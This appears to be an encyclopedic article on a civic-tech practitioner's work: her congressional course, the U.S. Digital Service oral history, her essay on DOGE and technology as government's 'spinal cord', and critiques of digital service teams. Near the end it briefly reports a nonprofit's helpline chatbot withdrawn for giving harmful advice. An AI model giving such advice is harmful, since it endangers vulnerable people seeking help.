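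Her newest teaching project is a six-week course for congressional staff from both parties and both chambers. The McCourt School of Public Policy's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* credits her with designing and leading it, with funding from the Hewlett and Packard foundations. The course is based on the idea that a law succeeds or fails when an agency carries it out, which now nearly always involves technology. Participants use case studies to learn how legislators can make laws easier to carry out.

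The same description calls Tavoulareas "a founder of the U.S. Digital Service". This overstates her role, since she was a founding member only of the team at the VA.

The McCourt School first advertised the fellowship for October to December, apparently in 2025, but that session seems not to have happened. The school counts participants from spring 2026, when there were 23, followed by 32 in the fall. It planned to take applications for another group in spring 2027.

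## The oral history of the U.S. Digital Service and her views on technology in government

Tavoulareas spent six years on a history of the U.S. Digital Service (USDS), where she had worked. She worked on it with Kathy Pham, one of the first product and engineering staff at USDS, who now teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School. They published it in 2025 as a website, *U.S. Digital Service Origins*.

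The site covers 2009 to 2015 and holds nearly 50 interviews with people who planned, started or shaped USDS, according to Digital Government Hub's *United States Digital Service Origins* (2025). It also has a timeline, biographies and the curators' analysis of lessons from the interviews. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard institute where Pham is an affiliate, says the interview transcripts are complete, so other historians can use them to check the analysis.

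According to the Shorenstein Center's *The Story of the United States Digital Service*, Tavoulareas and Pham were trying to save knowledge that people in government tend to lose as they hurry to the next task. USDS was especially likely to lose it. One of the unit's values was "optimize for results, not optics", and a longtime employee told *Fortune* that staff deliberately let agencies take the credit. That probably helped USDS win allies, but it left the public with little idea of what the unit did.

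### How USDS began and worked

According to the interviews, USDS had its beginnings years before the HealthCare.gov failure that is usually given as its origin, among people who were already trying to bring technologists into government. Other evidence supports this account. Jennifer Pahlka, the founder of the non-profit Code for America, became deputy U.S. CTO in June 2013 after visiting Britain's Government Digital Service, according to Wikipedia's article *United States Digital Service*. That was four months before HealthCare.gov opened. The crisis may still have been necessary, since it gave the White House an urgent reason to create the unit and a group of engineers to start it with.

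In *Revisiting the Origins of Civic Tech*, Tavoulareas and Pham told Don Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, what they had learned about the unit's methods. They gave much of the credit to small teams that combined several kinds of experts and had the backing of an agency's top leaders. Team members sat with the employees and contractors who ran a system day to day. These workers rarely spoke to the agency's leaders, so USDS often heard about problems that the leaders had not.

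A project normally began with a "discovery sprint", in which the team studied the problem for about two weeks before making a diagnosis and recommending changes. They watched public servants at work, explored the systems and included members of the public who used the service. The obstacle in the refugee project was an ink stamp, and in other projects it was often a purchasing rule, a hiring problem or an outdated policy.

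USDS also had its own recruitment team from the start. The team assessed both candidates' technical skill and how well they worked with other people, because the curators found that the technology was usually the easier part of the job.

### The limits of founders interviewing founders

Both curators belonged to the group they studied, which gave them access and a good sense of what to ask but also shaped whose memories they collected. The Shorenstein Center describes the interviewees as founders, early leaders and innovators in the agencies. Contractors and officials who clashed with USDS might tell parts of the story differently. At the VA, for instance, the staff who ran the older application system had reasons for wanting to pause the new health care form.

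Memory is another problem. If the interviews began around 2019, people were recalling events from at least four years earlier, and sometimes a decade earlier. Nitze's recollection that only eight veterans had ever used the VA's old online form shows how wrong a well-placed witness can be about a number. The archive is more reliable on what people were trying to do and how they persuaded others, which official documents rarely record.

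The lessons about success are the hardest to test. People who took part in successful projects remember small teams and senior backing, but some failed projects may have had both. Testing the lessons would require comparing these projects with teams that had the same advantages and achieved little. The archive also stops in 2015, too early to show which of the unit's changes lasted.

Tavoulareas is planning a second archive, the Civic Tech Memory Bank, on the wider civic tech movement in the United States. FWD50 calls it "forthcoming", and her biography on *In Plain Language*, Reletter's directory page for her newsletter, lists her as co-curator. It does not seem to have opened yet.

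### From USDS to DOGE

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump renamed USDS the U.S. DOGE Service and made it the base for his cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The businessman Elon Musk led the effort without holding the title. He argued that the country was heading for bankruptcy because interest on the national debt had overtaken defence spending.

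In *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency*, Goldman (2025) followed the change through interviews with current and former staff. A week after the order, managers told employees that the agency they had joined no longer existed. On 14 February, an anonymous DOGE account sent dismissal emails to about a third of the staff. Another 21 resigned later that month, saying they would not use their skills to "dismantle critical public services". The administration then named Amy Gleason, a former USDS adviser, as acting administrator.

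Musk was leaving the effort by June 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Civic tech leaders worry DOGE is ‘tarnishing’ its tools to improve government*. Trump's order had set DOGE's temporary organisation to end on 4 July 2026, but in November 2025 Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body.

### Technology as the "spinal cord" of government

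Those dismissed included the official in charge of information security for VA.gov, the successor to the website Tavoulareas's team had built. Four days after the dismissals, Tech Policy Press published her article *DOGE Understands Something the US Policy Establishment Does Not* (2025). She wrote that she had kept fairly quiet until then while she took in what was happening.

Tavoulareas argues that over several decades, the government handed the job of building its technology to private companies, and that most of its own employees now only "manage" what contractors produce. Policy experts, she says, came to treat technology as a detail to sort out after the important decisions. She thinks this separation of policy from technology has caused much of the government's dysfunction, because a policy reaches people through technology. Even when a law creates a benefit, an agency can't pay it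 if its software can't calculate the amount.

Tavoulareas calls technology the "spinal cord" of an institution. Whoever controls the systems can speed up a policy or block it. She and many of her colleagues spent about ten years trying to convince lawmakers, academics and journalists of this, with little success. She argued that DOGE understood this at once and used it to take power.

As more specific evidence, she told Moynihan that DOGE went first to USDS, rather than to policy offices or the suites of cabinet secretaries. She said it went next to the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, then to the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's technology and contracting, and then to the Treasury.

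This order fits her argument, but it also has a simpler explanation. DOGE wanted to cut staff and contracts, so the offices that managed them were obvious places to start, and the president had put DOGE in USDS. A reader of the interview made another objection, that technology gives access to power but the people at the top still decide how to use it. The history of USDS supports this objection, because its engineers had worked on important federal systems for a decade without gaining anything like the influence of DOGE, which had the president's support. Moynihan told the news site Nextgov/FCW, in the article that Route Fifty carried, that people in civic tech had long complained of having no powerful champion at the centre of government.

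Even so, the president's support would have achieved less without access to the systems, because an order to stop a payment or dismiss an employee takes effect faster when the person giving it can reach the software. The essay is therefore convincing about the importance of technical control, but it understates the political authority that let DOGE take it. DOGE's record also supports only half of the claim that technology can "accelerate or obstruct" policy, since it showed how quickly a small group could obstruct. Merici Vinton, a former deputy head of Direct File, the tax agency's free online filing service, told Nextgov/FCW that DOGE had "built nothing".

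In the rest of the essay, Tavoulareas asks what government technology is for. At USDS, a broken website often gave the team a reason to get involved, and they could then look for the purchasing or hiring problem that lay behind it. Designers were important because their job was to understand other people's problems, which she thinks should also be the job of policy. She cites the phone maker Nokia as a warning, arguing that it lost its market because it valued only information it could measure.

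She criticizes the government that DOGE inherited, writing that it wastes billions of dollars a year on software that doesn't work or that nobody needs. USDS took ten years to convince the White House office responsible for paperwork rules that research with users was legal. But she objects that DOGE presented the public with a choice between slow improvement and destruction, when USDS had been pushing for faster change from inside.

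### Institutional inertia, data and outcomes

Tavoulareas calls technology the government's spinal cord, but she also told Moynihan that it is "neither the problem nor the solution". She thinks the underlying problems are rules and habits that have built up over decades. People run into these problems through technology, but a new website will not remove them.

Tavoulareas named institutional inertia as one of the main challenges for civic tech. Large public organisations reward visible activity and tend to protect their own procedures, even those that the people they serve would be better off without. Outsiders are useful because they haven't learned to accept this. She said that if they stay too long, they adapt and stop challenging the institution. She found this uncomfortable to say after watching DOGE's outsiders at work, and admitted she was "not quite sure what to do with that".

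Her discomfort is reasonable, because DOGE shows that being an outsider is not enough. The oral history suggests that a better test is whether newcomers study the work and earn the trust of the people who do it before changing anything. USDS tried to do both. Her view also implies that such a unit must keep replacing its staff and so lose some experience.

Tavoulareas's second complaint was what she called the "deification" of quantitative data. She said that in government and in the policy schools where she has taught, people value what they can measure and neglect what they could simply observe. Numbers cover only part of a problem and explain little about why it exists.

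The VA's health care application partly supports her view. Officials misread the low count of online applications, and watching someone try to apply would have corrected them. But the team still needed browser statistics to show how common the problem was. Tavoulareas's point works best as a warning against using numbers alone. She goes too far in suggesting that they offer almost no insight into causes, because if many people abandon a form at the same question, for instance, a designer knows where to look.

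She also distinguishes outputs from outcomes. An output is something an organisation produces, such as a website, while an outcome is a change for the person using it, such as a veteran getting medical care. Government incentives favour outputs because they are easy to see and count. Pahlka made a related point in her interview for the archive: "People thought we were saying technology will fix it. We were not."

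The published evidence for her own team's best-known project only partly meets this demanding standard. The shorter waits are closer to an outcome than the number of online applications, which measures use of the form.

### What USDS and DOGE had in common

Tavoulareas conceded to Moynihan that USDS and DOGE "start from the same basic premise", that the government is failing to deliver what it has promised the public. Others in the field have been less willing to see a connection. Vinton told Nextgov/FCW that there was "no overlap" between DOGE and civic tech. Vinton was talking mostly about methods and results, though, and on those Tavoulareas also sees deep differences. She described three changes:

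- **Structure.** USDS had belonged to the office of the federal chief information officer. DOGE became a separate part of the Executive Office of the President, which she compared to the standing of the National Security Council. Some people at USDS had wanted this kind of independence during Obama's second term.
- **Mission.** The orders creating DOGE gave it the goals of efficiency, cost-cutting and modernising software. The U.S. Digital Service's *Our mission* gives its purpose as "to deliver better government services to the American people through technology and design". Only software modernisation appears in both, and for USDS it was a means of improving a service.
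- **Personnel.** DOGE mainly wanted engineers and software developers. USDS hired many engineers too, but designers and product managers also helped to decide what it worked on and how.

The change in structure is weak evidence about the two groups' values, since USDS staff had wanted something similar for themselves. The difference in mission matters most because it determines what counts as success. A team that aims to cut spending can count closing a service as a success, while a team that aims to improve the service has to ask what happens to the people who relied on it.

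Tavoulareas says civic tech is about "effectiveness, not efficiency", which overstates the contrast. In the same interview, Pham included efficiency among the aims of groups like USDS, as does the Shorenstein Center's summary of the oral history. Nitze had promoted the VA's digital work to the first Trump administration partly as a way to save money. USDS cared about cost, but it did not consider savings enough reason to make a service worse.

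### Whether the methods could spread

The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy organisation, has published a broader criticism of digital service teams, based largely on the views of people who worked in them. In January 2026, *Introducing Digital Service Retros* (Vinton, Overmann and Barofsky, 2026) invited current and former staff, and people who had worked alongside them, to a series of workshops on what had succeeded and failed. The Beeck Center and the Better Government Lab, a research group that Moynihan co-directs, were partners. The two had already interviewed nearly 50 former federal technologists for their own project, which was separate from *U.S. Digital Service Origins*.

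More than 100 people took part in the wider project. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results*, they shared a concern that a talented team could build a good product and win over a few allies without changing how its agency worked. Direct File, for example, worked well but did not change the IRS. Teams depended on temporary hiring powers and special exceptions, and often passed on what they knew by word of mouth, so each new team had to win many of the same arguments again.

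Participants also complained that federal teams had no shared strategy and competed for money and staff. Many agencies came to see having a digital team as an achievement in itself, though by Tavoulareas's own standard such a team is only an output. The teams also had no common measures of quality, so they were "grading their own homework".

The organisers belong to the field they criticise. Vinton helped run Direct File, which the recommendations present as a model, and Overmann worked at USDS. Their praise for Direct File therefore warrants some caution. Their account of failure is more persuasive because people in the field had little reason to exaggerate it.

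The VA is a partial exception, since Vets.gov became the basis of the department's main website and the Veterans Experience Office built its own design practice. But the VA team had strong backing from senior officials, and its charter still expired in 2019.

Tavoulareas has no known published reply to this criticism. Her remarks to Moynihan offer a partial explanation, since an agency that rewards visible outputs has little reason to copy a method whose first result is a better understanding of the problem. She also said that lasting change must include helping the government buy technology well, which is close to the Federation's call to fix purchasing and hiring rules so that teams no longer need exceptions.

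Tavoulareas and the Federation disagree more about staffing. She worries that outsiders lose their edge if they stay, while the Federation thinks that relying on short appointments prevents good methods from spreading. It recommends permanent teams organised around something a person needs to do, such as renewing a passport, with programme staff and lawyers working beside the technologists. Such a team should be harder to disband, because people still need passports under a new president. Agencies could still bring in outsiders for limited terms, as long as permanent staff kept the work going.

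The features that the oral history credits for USDS's success may therefore also have limited its reach. A small team with a powerful sponsor can get around a bad rule quickly, but the rule still applies to everyone else, and the next sponsor may not care.

### Artificial intelligence and technology at home

Tavoulareas has made no known public statement on how governments should use artificial intelligence. Her comments on AI mostly concern consumer products and family life. In the Tech Policy Press essay, she complained that companies had abandoned the design methods behind their best products in favour of AI, and that the products had become worse. Her examples included Google's search results and the inaccurate AI news summaries that Apple had to withdraw.

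The closest she has come to public services is a newsletter issue from about 2023, "Chatbots + Service Delivery", listed by Reletter. It covered the National Eating Disorder Association, a non-profit that decided to replace a human-staffed helpline and then took down its chatbot for giving harmful advice.

In *Hello, this is Home Screen* (May 2025), she announced a newsletter and podcast about how technology affects people's lives and relationships. On the *Home Screen Podcast*, she asks people who design, build or study technology how they handle it in their own homes. She has also discussed children, AI and attention as a podcast guest, in Consequence of Habit's *Designed to Keep You Hooked*.
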